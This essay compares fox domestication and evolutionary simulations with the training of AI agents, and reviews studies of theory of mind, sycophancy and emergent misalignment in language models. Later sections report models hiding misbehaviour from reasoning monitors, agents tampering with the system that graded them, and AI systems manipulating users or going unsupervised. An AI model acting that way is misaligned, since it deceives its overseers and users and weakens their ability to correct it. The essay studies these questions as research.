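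In simulated populations of ten, reciprocators, altruists and selfish agents played a stream of games that were never the same twice. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied. Reciprocators became the most common type when each pair interacted at least three times, and they remained so until agents made mistakes in about 30% of their choices. They also succeeded when pairs met only once, as long as enough other agents were watching, but selfish agents won when observers misperceived 7.5% or more of actions.

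In simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma without reciprocators, agents that always defected took over unless mistakes were rare or the benefits of cooperation were large relative to the sacrifice. The simple cooperative strategies failed once agents made mistakes in more than 10% of moves, while reciprocators could still win at error rates of 20–30%.

This comparison does not isolate theory of mind, because removing the reciprocators removes both their concern for others and their ability to infer what others value. The altruists and selfish agents in the first experiment offer a better comparison. An altruist behaves like a reciprocator whose belief is fixed at 1, and a selfish agent like one whose belief is fixed at 0. Both did worse than reciprocators when pairs met three times or more. Agents therefore did best when they combined concern for others with the ability to work out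 who deserved it.

So the model does support the reverse order, in which social inference makes cooperation stable. This resembles Wrangham's account of human self-domestication, in which social intelligence came before the fall in aggression. But the model cannot show how social inference evolved, because its designers supplied it complete. They also gave reciprocators a list of all the types they might meet and imposed no fitness penalty for social inference, whereas McNally and colleagues penalized every neuron. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues think the benefits of cooperation may also drive the evolution of theory of mind.

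### The self-domestication loop

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) combines the two directions in a loop. In a growing population, more people have the chance to break the group's rules, for example through reactive aggression. The group punishes aggressors, sometimes by killing them, so inherited aggression declines over generations. People become more tolerant of those outside their family, which gives them more opportunity to develop communication and eventually language. Better communication then makes it easier to agree on whom to punish, and the loop repeats.

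Leibo and colleagues proposed this loop only in words and listed building one in a simulation as an open question. *Self-Domestication and Human Evolution* (Benítez-Burraco, Clay and Kempe, 2020) also called for models of the feedback between culture and biological evolution.

Researchers have simulated some of the steps in the by-product hypothesis. In one experiment that Leibo and colleagues describe, agents shared a limited resource, and some learned to punish those who took too much. But these agents changed their behaviour by learning, so the punishment did not remove aggressive individuals from a breeding population. Leibo and colleagues rely on experiments with people for the claim that communication improves punishment. They cite no simulation of the step that matters most for the hypothesis, from lower inherited aggression to better communication.

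*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that Leibo co-wrote, gives domestication a different role. It argues that individuals often become simpler as their group becomes more tightly organised. Cells in a body can no longer live alone, and some social insects have specialised castes with smaller brains. Intelligent members may be more useful to a group, but simpler ones are easier to control. The paper argues that domesticated mammals, which have small brains and friendly, juvenile behaviour, fit this pattern, and suggests that humans may too.

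If this is right, selection for friendliness could make individuals less intelligent even as the group becomes more capable. But the tame foxes do not fit this pattern, because their brains did not shrink. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues review simulations of arms races, learning from others and simple communication. They consider each only a partial success and propose combining them, but the combination would still not show what happens when selection lowers aggression.

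### Programs that rarely steal

*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, September 2026) reports a simulation in which cooperation and computation evolve together without a fitness score. The population is 16,384 short computer programs, each starting as 32 random bytes. Programs meet in pairs and can reproduce only by overwriting their partner's code with their own. Each program receives 24 units of energy per meeting and uses one for every instruction, and the program with more energy runs faster. A program can also steal energy from its partner, but a fifth of what it takes is lost.

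Programs that could copy themselves emerged from the random code, and stealing remained rare even when partners met at random and could not remember each other. This is partly because a program that steals heavily can use up the energy the pair needs before it finishes copying itself. Wasted energy does not fully explain the result, however. When the researchers made stealing easier to evolve, about a fifth of programs stole, and this share hardly changed whether thieves kept 25% or 95% of what they took. In a simpler model, Jha and colleagues found that a design choice about timing could reverse the outcome. Defectors took over if reproduction depended on energy gained in the current meeting, while cooperators took over if it depended on energy held beforehand.

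Cooperation here means only not stealing. A cooperative program still tries to erase its partner, so it is hardly friendly.

Less stealing was also not enough to make programs more complex. When every program received the same energy, stealing was rare whether programs met at random or met only their neighbours. Yet the code became more complex when programs met only their neighbours, perhaps because copies of the same program stayed close together. In a variant that allowed programs to give energy away, code became more complex in one population where sharing spread and simpler in one where stealing spread. This fits a link between cooperation and complexity, but the two populations also had different rules about which program's energy was used to run each instruction.

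The closest thing to a social test was an arithmetic task. A program could earn energy by adding a fixed number to its own input, or by adding its partner's input to its own. Two programs that both solved the joint task earned more than two that worked alone, but a program earned the most by working alone while its partner solved the joint task. Most programs still came to favour the joint task, and neighbours solved it more often than randomly paired programs did.

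A program could succeed by reading a number from its partner's memory, without working out its partner's goal. When Jha and colleagues instead made programs find their own way of sharing that number, success on the joint task fell sharply, so cooperation had not also produced an ability to communicate.

### Robots with a set temperament

*Pros and cons of sociality across ecological niches* (Miletitch, Cambier and colleagues, 2026) reports the simulation closest to the fox experiment, because it varied temperament itself. Its simulated robots live in two nests, search for food and play a naming game, in which one robot sends a word to another. Through many such exchanges, the swarm can settle on a shared word. The researchers made the robots of each nest either social or aggressive. A social robot is more likely to accept a message, while an aggressive one is more likely to attack the sender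 and drive it back to its nest. Each robot remembers its last ten games with every other robot and becomes more willing to interact with those it has understood.

Social robots usually collected more food than aggressive ones in the short term. When food was plentiful, however, a social temperament consistently helped only if there were no aggressive competitors.

The set-up partly resembles unmasking, because both kinds of robot have the same ability to learn words and the social ones are readier to use it. But Miletitch and colleagues assigned the temperaments instead of breeding for them, and built in the rule that social robots play more language games. Robots can also agree on a word without inferring what another robot wants or knows.

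### The missing experiment

The table shows what determined success in the main models and which causal order each supports.

| Model | What determined success | Order it supports |
|---|---|---|
| McNally and colleagues | Game payoff minus a penalty for neurons | Opportunities to cooperate favour intelligence directly |
| *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* | Game payoff minus the cost of deliberating | Dependable cooperation reduces the need to think |
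| Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues | Game payoff | Social inference makes cooperation stable |
| Jha and colleagues | Copying oneself with limited energy | Cooperation and computation evolve together, without social inference |
| Miletitch and colleagues | Food collected, with temperament assigned | A social temperament helps foraging in some environments |

None of these models selects for low aggression alone and then measures social inference, so none directly tests the by-product hypothesis. A simulation that did so could avoid several of the problems with the fox studies.

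In such an experiment, one evolved neural network would control both how an agent reacts to others and how it looks for food, so that temperament and social skill could share genes but would not have to. Some founders would come from populations in which watching others helps agents find food, and some from populations of solitary agents, because selection for tameness should unmask social skill only in the first group. In each generation of the tame lines, the researcher would expose each agent to an approaching stranger, then breed the tenth of the population that fled and attacked least. The stranger's movements would reveal nothing about food, and how well agents forage or predict would not affect which ones are bred. Control lines would have the same number of parents, chosen at random. Twenty lines of each kind, all with separate founders, would show how much change drift alone can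 produce.

After fifty generations, agents from every line would choose between two food sites while a partner stood beside the empty one and signalled towards the full one, so an agent that simply approached the partner would choose wrongly. The researcher could also check whether each network's activity reveals where the partner is signalling, which is impossible with the foxes. If the control agents' networks contained this information but the agents did not act on it, selection for tameness would have led agents to use an ability they already had. Selection would have changed what the agents could work out if only the tame agents' networks contained the information.

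## From breeding animals to training artificial agents

The fox results invite an argument by analogy about artificial agents:

1. Breeding foxes only for tameness made them better at reading people, although nobody bred them for that skill.
2. Training selects among an artificial agent's possible dispositions much as breeders select among animals.
3. Whatever linked tameness to social skill in the foxes has a counterpart in artificial agents.
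4. Training an agent to cooperate with people should therefore make it better at reading them too.

The claim about foxes is shaky because it rests on a single tame line and on scores that the foxes' liking for human hands might explain. The comparison between training and breeding is stronger. The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that the link between tameness and social skill has a counterpart in artificial agents.

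### Why training resembles breeding

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. In *post-training*, developers shape how it behaves, for example by rewarding answers that people rate as helpful.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training AI with natural selection. Evolution favoured humans who left more children, yet humans use contraception, so selecting for a result need not produce a creature that wants it. Breeding is a closer comparison in one respect, because breeders decide where animals live and which behaviour lets them mate, much as developers choose the training text, tasks and rewards. Breeders also wanted dogs that behaved well around people, and to a large extent they got them. They never needed the dogs to want as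 many puppies as possible.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, treat a population as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Today's AI systems meet that test because developers decide which ones to build, release and retire. Breeders of many kinds of dog favoured meekness and obedience, and people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out deceitful or power-hungry systems in a similar way.

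Domestication in this sense does not make an animal or a machine safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. Breeding can also have unwelcome side effects. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Breeders selected for traits without knowing how genes worked. AI developers only partly understand how their models work, so selecting for one trait may likewise produce others they did not expect.

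### Competition among developers

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects selection to favour selfish AI systems. He argues that AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection: they vary, new ones resemble old ones, and some spread more than others. Competing companies will adopt whichever agents get the best results. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, so it will often do better, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks doubts that human choice changes this outcome much, since competition pushes companies to choose the most competitive agent.

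Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions, so meeting them does not by itself show that selection favours selfishness. The outcome depends on what the selectors want. Flying has become much safer even though airlines compete, because passengers care about safety and regulators require it.

The disagreement depends a good deal on whether selectors can see the trait they care about. Passengers hear about crashes and a fox breeder can see a bite, but a chatbot's users may not notice that it is flattering them to keep them talking.

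Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model this problem mathematically. Some AI systems use part of their resources to help humans, while others use everything to copy themselves. Occasionally a shared failure hits many copies at once, and humans help to restore them. Selection can favour helpfulness if humans mainly restore the systems that helped them. It favours no helpfulness at all if humans are too inaccurate in identifying those systems, or if the systems become good enough at restoring themselves, even when humans identify the helpful ones perfectly.

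Boudry and Friederich limit their own argument in a similar way. They agree with Hendrycks that selection could favour self-preservation and dominance if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, or "go feral". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, likewise separate "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They think AI safety researchers have underestimated the danger. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that current methods, which repeatedly vary and select models or prompts, still count as domestication because humans set the benchmarks. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpfulness that humans establish through control fades once control ends, unless people's support continues to reward it, so the comparison with the foxes applies only while people continue to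 do the selecting.

### By-product or direct reward

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) argues that when people copy and select agents by their behaviour, the habits that last are those the environment actually rewards. For language models, that is often social skill itself. Hendrycks points out that an AI product spreads more easily if it is useful or merely appears useful. Both are easier for a system that can work out what its users want.

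Post-training a language model to be helpful also rewards skill at reading people. Suppose a user writes that her sister has stopped answering her messages and asks how to word another one. People will probably prefer an answer that recognises that the user is hurt and may be about to make things worse. If developers reward that answer, they reward this skill along with helpfulness. Miklósi and Topál suspected an overlap between training and test in the foxes, and in language models that overlap is often obvious.

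An improvement in social skill after ordinary post-training is therefore poor evidence that social skill can arise as a by-product of training for friendliness. A fair counterpart of the fox experiment would reward only behaviour that requires no insight into people, such as staying civil when insulted or taking no more than a fixed share in a game. Testers would then measure whether the model had become better at inferring what people believe or want. If the training examples of civil replies came from unusually perceptive writers, the model could learn perceptiveness by imitating them.

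### Changing parameters instead of choosing parents

"Selection" can refer to two processes in AI development. Developers choose which models to release, which is quite like choosing which foxes to breed. Within a single model, however, most of the change comes from *gradient descent*. A program calculates how a small change to each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, would affect the model's error in training. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce that error.

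| | Breeding foxes | Gradient descent | Choosing models to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Which genes are common in the line | The parameters of one model | Which models are in use |
| Source of improvement | Differences the animals already have, and rare mutations | A calculated correction to each parameter | Differences in design, data and training |
| Who sets the standard | Breeders | Developers | Developers, customers and regulators |
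| Does learning pass to the next generation? | No | A copy keeps everything | Yes, if the new model builds on the old one |

Post-training often includes a step in which the model produces several answers and the training makes the better-rated ones more likely. Although this step looks more like breeding, it selects among answers from one model, so it is closer to training a dog than to breeding one.

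A by-product is still possible under gradient descent, and a formula much like the geneticists' one describes it. Let L_C be the model's error on the cooperation training and L_S its error on a test of reading people. Each error has a gradient, g_C or g_S, which lists how fast that error rises as each parameter increases. After one small step of cooperation training, the change in the social error is approximately

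ΔL_S ≈ −η × |g_C| × |g_S| × cos φ

where η is the step size, |g_C| and |g_S| are the lengths of the two gradients, and φ is the angle between them. The cosine runs from −1 to 1 and plays the part of the genetic correlation. At 0, cooperation training leaves social skill unchanged, and below 0 it makes the model worse at reading people. A step of training on the social test itself would reduce the error by η × |g_S|². If the two gradients are equally long and the cosine is 0.3, cooperation training improves social skill 30% as fast as direct training does, which is close to the figure in the earlier breeding example.

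The cosine in the formula can be positive, negative or zero. For two random directions in a model with a billion parameters, it would typically be about 0.00003 in size. Gradients are not random, because both tasks use the same network, so the cosine could be much further from zero in either direction. Developers can calculate it for a given model, whereas geneticists would need data on thousands of related dogs to estimate the equivalent. The formula holds only for a small step, though, and the cosine may change during training.

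Gradient descent also causes fewer chance changes than breeding does. In a small fox line, genetic drift and genes close to the selected ones can change traits unrelated to tameness, but gradient descent leaves a parameter mostly unchanged if it has no influence on the rewarded behaviour. The order of the training examples and the model's random starting point still introduce chance, but developers can repeat training with different random choices far more easily than breeders can start a second line of foxes.

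### Which routes from temperament to skill carry over

#### Unmasking

Unlike a fox, a newly pretrained model has no inherited fear of people that could hide its abilities. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models also lack the drives towards self-preservation and dominance that natural selection produced in animals, because the models produce outputs for others and take their goals from users' prompts.

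A model's abilities can go unused for reasons other than fear. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so if a user types a worried question, it may add three more, as if continuing a forum page. Post-training gets it to answer the question. Its score on a test of social understanding could then rise sharply without any change in what it can work out, just as a dog's score can rise when the dog stops refusing to choose.

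A model's social intelligence probably comes largely from pretraining. Novels, advice columns and arguments between strangers contain a great deal about what people want and how they misunderstand each other. Heylighen argues that models absorb human values as well as knowledge from such text. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites findings that later training tends to change mainly a model's later layers, leaving the earlier ones, which represent beliefs, largely untouched. If that is right, much of a model's social knowledge is in place before developers shape its disposition.

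Like the wolves in Hare and Tomasello's hypothesis, a language model has social skill before it becomes friendly. But the wolves had to apply to humans a skill they used with other wolves, while a model learns about humans from the start. Unmasking is therefore plausible for language models as long as the obstacle is a failure to respond helpfully rather than fear, but it cannot raise a model's skill above what pretraining provided.

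Cooperation training could also hide social skill. Suppose a user describes a business partner who keeps making excuses for postponing a promised payment, and asks the model to agree that all is well. A model with a strong tendency to please may agree, even if it would have recognized the excuses as suspicious in a neutral test. Anyone who judged the model by its replies to the user would underestimate its social skill.

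#### More time to learn about people

Tame foxes have longer to get used to people while they are young, but a model's developer decides how long it trains and on what material, regardless of its temperament. If a model's parameters stay fixed once it is in use, it learns nothing lasting from pleasant conversations. Friendliness could still improve social skill through experience if an agreeable model attracted more users and the developer trained its successor on their conversations. But a developer could also buy or collect such conversations without making the model any friendlier.

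The by-product route fits some other agents better. A household robot that keeps learning from what it sees and gets a reward for staying near people would observe more human behaviour than one that avoids them.

Each fox pup must learn about people for itself, so a longer sensitive period helps every generation. Artificial agents have much less need for this route to social intelligence, because a copied model starts with everything the original had learned. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describing the work by Müller and colleagues, notes that evolving AI could inherit acquired traits.

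#### Shared parameters

One parameter in a neural network can influence many kinds of output, much as one gene can affect temperament and social cognition separately. Training a model to be considerate might strengthen its representation of other people's needs, which could help it predict what they will do. It might equally strengthen a tendency to assume that people mean well, which would make the model worse at recognising liars. Shared parameters are therefore a reason to look for side effects on social intelligence, but we cannot infer from them whether those effects will improve it or impair it.

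Of the three routes, only this one could let cooperation training give a language model social understanding that it lacked after pretraining, without new experience of people. The fox experiment did not separate the three routes, so it cannot settle whether this happens.

### Why social skill does not show cooperation

The argument so far is that a cooperative disposition can lead to social skill. It does not follow that an agent which reads people well is probably cooperative, though someone who talks to a perceptive, tactful chatbot might conclude that it has good intentions.

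Even if every cooperative agent were socially skilled, uncooperative ones could be skilled too. In a hypothetical group of 100 language models, 50 are cooperative. Because all of them learned about people in pretraining, 99% of the cooperative models and 95% of the uncooperative ones pass a test of social understanding. Passing therefore raises the probability that a model is cooperative only from 50% to 51%. Passing would be informative only if uncooperative models usually failed, as very frightened foxes might.

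Genetic correlations work in both directions. If selecting for tameness improves gesture-reading in foxes, selecting for gesture-reading should make them tamer. The same is true of a small step of gradient descent, since the angle between two gradients does not depend on which comes first. But this symmetry only describes how one trait changes when someone selects for the other from a given starting point. We can't use it to infer the disposition of a model that is already skilled, because the skill may have come from somewhere else.

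An agent can also behave cooperatively without a cooperative disposition. Hendrycks points out that agents may cooperate because they cannot compete, because it suits their interests, or because they are disposed to. These reasons are hard to tell apart while an agent has little power. If an agent lacks the disposition, skill at reading people helps it behave well for as long as doing so serves its interests.

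Noticing that a patient is frightened can help a doctor explain the treatment more gently, or help a swindler sell a useless cure. Hendrycks expects some AI systems to use an understanding of human psychology to manipulate or deceive. He also describes how people can be influenced without any intention to deceive them. They are more likely to become attached to systems that are charming or funny, or that imitate a dead relative, and may then object to switching them off. Such systems would spread because they appeal to people, whether or not they benefit them.

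Skill at predicting an evaluator is also useful for avoiding correction. Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an AI system might work out which traits developers select against and hide them. They reply that a system would have no reason to hide a selfish motive unless it already had one, so the objection assumes what Hendrycks set out to explain. This is a good reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness, but it offers little reassurance about deception, since a model might acquire a motive to deceive in another way, perhaps from schemers in its training text. Boudry and Friederich accept that their argument does not rule out other kinds of dangerous deception.

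Lo and Zhao cite research in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Lo and Zhao also describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. The grader was a computer system, so the agents were not exactly reading a person, but an agent could approach a human evaluator in the same way.

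If cooperation training improves social skill, it also makes a later failure of cooperation more dangerous. An agent that became better at reading people while its goals were harmless would keep that skill if further training or a user's instructions changed those goals.

### Dogs and cats as a test case

Cats are a useful check on this reasoning because, unlike dogs, they have no long history of working with people and mostly caught mice by themselves. Boudry and Friederich note that biologists often regard house cats as not fully domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Yet cats generally live peacefully with people.

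So an animal can be peaceable without a history of joint work, or even full human control of its breeding. Similarly, a developer might not need to make an agent especially good at reading people before making it safe to live with. Cats depend on their owners for food and shelter, which may help make them peaceable, much as dependence on human help does in Lo and Zhao's model.

Cats also slightly support the idea that selection for friendliness can produce social skill, since they can follow pointing gestures, which they hardly need to do to catch mice. But as with goats, only a comparison with wild relatives raised in the same way could show whether tameness is the reason.

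Cats' good behaviour towards their owners is weak evidence about what a language model would do with knowledge of people. A cat lacks that knowledge, could not plan much of a scheme, and is too small to do a person serious harm. A language model can acquire the knowledge from its training text. Dogs and cats are also a biased sample, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species.

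## Experiments on trained language models

Developers of open-weight language models, which anyone can download, often release both a *base* version, which has only gone through pretraining, and a post-trained version of the same model. Researchers can give both versions the same test of social reasoning, much like comparing foxes from before and after thirty generations of breeding. The comparison does not isolate friendliness, because post-training also teaches a model to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. It also leaves out the leading commercial models, whose developers rarely release the base versions. Most of the evidence therefore comes from models much less capable than the best ones of late 2026.

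### False beliefs before and after post-training

The usual test is the *false belief task*. In one example, David stores wine in the garage and goes out. While he is away, Marta moves it to the fridge. The model must complete the sentence "David thinks the wine is in the...". A model that only keeps track of the wine will answer "fridge", while one that keeps track of what David knows will answer "garage".

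In 2023, van Duijn and colleagues reported that post-trained models outperformed children on theory of mind tasks and base models did not. But as *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) points out, the study compared base and post-trained versions of the same model in only one case. The post-trained models might have done better because they were larger or were designed differently.

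*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on 192 short passages. The average model was right 56% of the time and the best 74.5%, compared with about 83% for people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Twenty-one of the models had undergone instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to do what a user asks, but it made no significant difference to accuracy.

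Base models learn to complete sentences, so a completion task may have put the tuned models at a disadvantage. Trott and colleagues therefore also asked those 21 models a direct question, in the format used in their training. The models' average score rose from 59.4% to 62%, though the best models did not improve. The rise is a small case of unmasking, because only the way of asking had changed.

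*Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) compared the two versions of each of five small models from 2023 and 2024. Each question had two possible answers, and a model's score was the probability it gave to the correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. The table gives averages across the five models.

| What the question tests | Base | Post-trained | Models that improved |
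|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the events of a story | 0.60 | 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| What a speaker is hinting at | 0.47 | 0.57 | 4 of 5 |
| Whether a remark is ironic | 0.54 | 0.57 | 4 of 5 |
| What someone unaware of a hidden fact will do | 0.35 | 0.31 | 1 of 5 |
| What someone a seller or provider has deceived will do | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0 of 5 |

The improvement on hints could be due to better reading or to more practice with multiple-choice questions, since scores on plain comprehension rose even more. The fall in the last row is harder to explain that way. The scores there are also below 0.5, so the models were favouring the wrong answer rather than guessing.

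The reason may lie in the questions. In one, Lisa buys a herbal tea without knowing that it contains a toxic dose of a sedative. The model has to say whether she will drink it or return it and report the company. The correct answer is that she will drink it, because she doesn't know it is toxic. But returning the tea is the responsible thing to do, and post-training rewards models for recommending responsible behaviour. A post-trained model might therefore favour returning the tea even if it could work out what Lisa knows. To check this, researchers could add stories in which the mistaken person does the responsible thing, for example by returning a harmless tea that she wrongly believes is toxic.

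### Predicting what people really do

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found a similar bias on a much larger scale. The researchers used 120 pairs of base and post-trained models to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. They gave each model the rules and the history so far, then compared the probability it assigned to each choice with what the person did. They also tested predictions for games played only once and for choices between lotteries. The table shows the number of pairs in which each version predicted better. It leaves out pairs in which neither version predicted well or one did not reliably give a usable answer.

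| Decisions to predict | Base version better | Post-trained version better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base versions still won by five to one when both versions received identical plain text, so the prompt format does not explain their lead. The post-trained versions also did no better when explicitly asked to predict what a human would do. With that wording, the base versions won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation.

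Shapira and colleagues think that post-training shifts a model's predictions towards behaviour that people approve of. In a game played once, people's choices are fairly close to what game theory recommends, so this bias does little harm. But over several rounds, people bluff, retaliate and respond to how the other player has treated them, so a model that expects everyone to be fair and sensible will predict badly.

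The researchers argue that post-trained models still have the relevant knowledge, because a general loss of ability would have hurt their predictions everywhere. But a model could predict one-off games from textbook game theory even if it had lost some of its knowledge about grudges. Training the post-trained models on a few hundred real decisions could test this. If their predictions recovered much faster than models usually learn a new skill, the knowledge was probably still there.

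These results count against the idea that a more cooperative model will automatically read people better. They don't show that cooperativeness was the cause, since post-training also changed many other things.

Predicting a partner's move and making good use of that prediction are separate skills. *Position* (2024), a critique of theory of mind benchmarks, reports that the chat versions of the older Llama 2 models tended to be worse than the base versions at predicting a partner's next move but better at choosing their own. That fits unmasking if post-training helped the models use what they knew about the partner, but post-training might only have improved their play. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that language models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly, and that neither larger models nor standard reasoning methods reliably fix this.

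*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) argues that instruction tuning does not significantly alter what models can do, citing a correlation between the scores of their base and tuned versions. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because the scores would still be perfectly correlated if tuning improved every model by the same amount.

Results from training models directly on theory of mind suggest how much improvement to expect as a by-product of training for friendliness. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) compares reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, with training a model to imitate correct answers. Reinforcement learning did 10.3% better than imitation on questions about what one character thinks another believes, but no better on simpler questions about what a character believes. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) argues that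 in small models the gains from such training do not carry over to new kinds of problem. If direct training gives such uneven results, a large improvement from training for friendliness would be surprising.

### Training for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, came much closer to selecting for friendliness alone. They collected 1,617 real conversations between people and a chatbot and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with more empathy and reassurance but the same factual content. They then trained five models to write in this style, all of which had already gone through ordinary post-training. The training did not reward the models for working out what users believed or wanted, although they may have picked up some insight into people by imitating GPT-4o.

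The warm models made more factual mistakes than the originals. On questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised these rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief.

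Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, neutral style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so the extra training alone did not cause the problem. The warm models scored about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They refused harmful requests about as often as before.

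So warmth training had a harmful by-product. The main tests measured factual accuracy, so the experiment does not show whether the warm models became better or worse at understanding people.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested agreeableness by prompting 13 models to play characters with different personalities. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters were more *sycophantic*, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter the user. But playing a character often made a model less sycophantic than it was by default. Because prompting does not change a model's parameters, these results show which traits the model associates with agreeable people, not what training for agreeableness would do.

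### Whether sycophancy is a social skill

Flattery can take a lot of skill, because the flatterer has to work out what the other person would like to hear. Most tests of sycophancy do not require a model to do this. In one example from Ibrahim and colleagues, the user asks for the capital of France and adds that she thinks it is London, so the model can agree with her by repeating her answer, without inferring what she would like to hear.

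A language model's agreement with a user may show deference, as a dog's obedience might, but only if the model can give the right answer itself. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only on questions that the model answers correctly when the user offers no opinion.

Evidence from inside one model also points to deference. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads carry an opinion stated in the prompt, while others help to retrieve the answer. Both kinds were already active in the base model. Post-training more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest opinion heads, so the model gave more weight to what the user said, but answer retrieval stayed almost unchanged.

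Giving some weight to a user's opinion is reasonable. Suppose a model is 90% sure of one of two answers, and a user who is right 60% of the time on such questions prefers the other. The odds in favour of the model's answer should fall from 9 to 1 to

9 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 6 to 1

so it should still be about 86% sure. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research showing that models move further towards users' beliefs than this kind of calculation allows. It also cites a 2025 study of seven model families, in which a user's simple statement of a wrong belief led models to agree 64% of the time on average.

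Much sycophancy appears before post-training, which is often blamed for it. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 versions of 30 models, saved at different points in training. They gave each model a short account of something a person had done and inserted a verdict as if the model had already given it. A user then disagreed, asked "Are you sure?" or made a neutral remark. The neutral remark was an important control because OLMo-3 7B, at one stage of its pretraining, abandoned its verdict 46% of the time even without pressure.

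Most of the models already tended to give way to a user's disagreement before post-training. In OLMo-3 7B, this tendency rose sharply when the developers added instruction-style text partway through training. Before the addition, disagreement raised the chance that the model changed its verdict by 24 percentage points more than a neutral remark did, and soon afterwards the difference was 59 points. Post-training typically changed the difference by about 11 points, but it increased in some models and decreased in others, so making a model more helpful does not necessarily make it more deferential.

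Models that started from the same base also gave in on different questions after different post-training. Two of them could give in equally often on average and still mislead different users. As with the single line of tame foxes, the results of one training run may therefore be a poor guide to the results of another.

The warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' study also made more mistakes when the user gave no opinion, so deference cannot explain all of the results. Their extra mistakes with sad users suggest that they responded to the sadness, but this took little skill because the users had said how they felt. The response was also poor. If a sad person asked whether a medicine was safe, a perceptive friend would comfort her and still give the correct answer.

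A better test of skilled flattery would leave the user's opinion unstated. For example, a user might ask whether a diet works after mentioning that she has spent a year persuading her family to follow it. If a model gave her a more favourable answer than it gave other people, that would show both deference and the social skill to infer what she hoped to hear.

### Side effects of narrow training

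Training can change traits that it was not meant to change. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes experiments in which Betley and colleagues trained several models on programming answers that contained security flaws. The models then behaved harmfully in conversations unrelated to programming, a result known as *emergent misalignment*. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code in conversations that presented it as educational.

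The educational version is a useful control because its code was also insecure, but its answers implied something different about whoever wrote them. A teacher may have good reason to show students a security flaw, while a programmer who slips one into a customer's software is careless or malicious. Training on insecure code without the educational purpose may have made the model behave more like a careless or malicious person in general.

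Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues that attributes emergent misalignment to "persona features", patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to kinds of character. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead emphasises that narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training.

If emergent misalignment happens because training selects a character, then training for friendliness could bring along other traits of the friendly people described in the pretraining text. Those might include perceptiveness, but might equally include gullibility. If it happens because training only erodes earlier safety training, then the new training uncovered harmful behaviour that was already there, and emergent misalignment would give us little reason to expect friendliness training to improve anything.

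On either explanation, narrow training can have wide side effects. But emergent misalignment changes how a model tends to behave, which need not affect the reasoning abilities that social skill depends on. A model could become hostile to everyone without getting better or worse at judging what they believe.

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring social skill. It reports that narrow training on manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic behaviour changed models' answers to personality questionnaires. One questionnaire covered *cognitive empathy*, the ability to recognise what others feel, and differences in training accounted for about a third of the variation in those scores. However, a questionnaire records how a model describes itself, and that description may be wrong, so researchers would also need a test with right and wrong answers.

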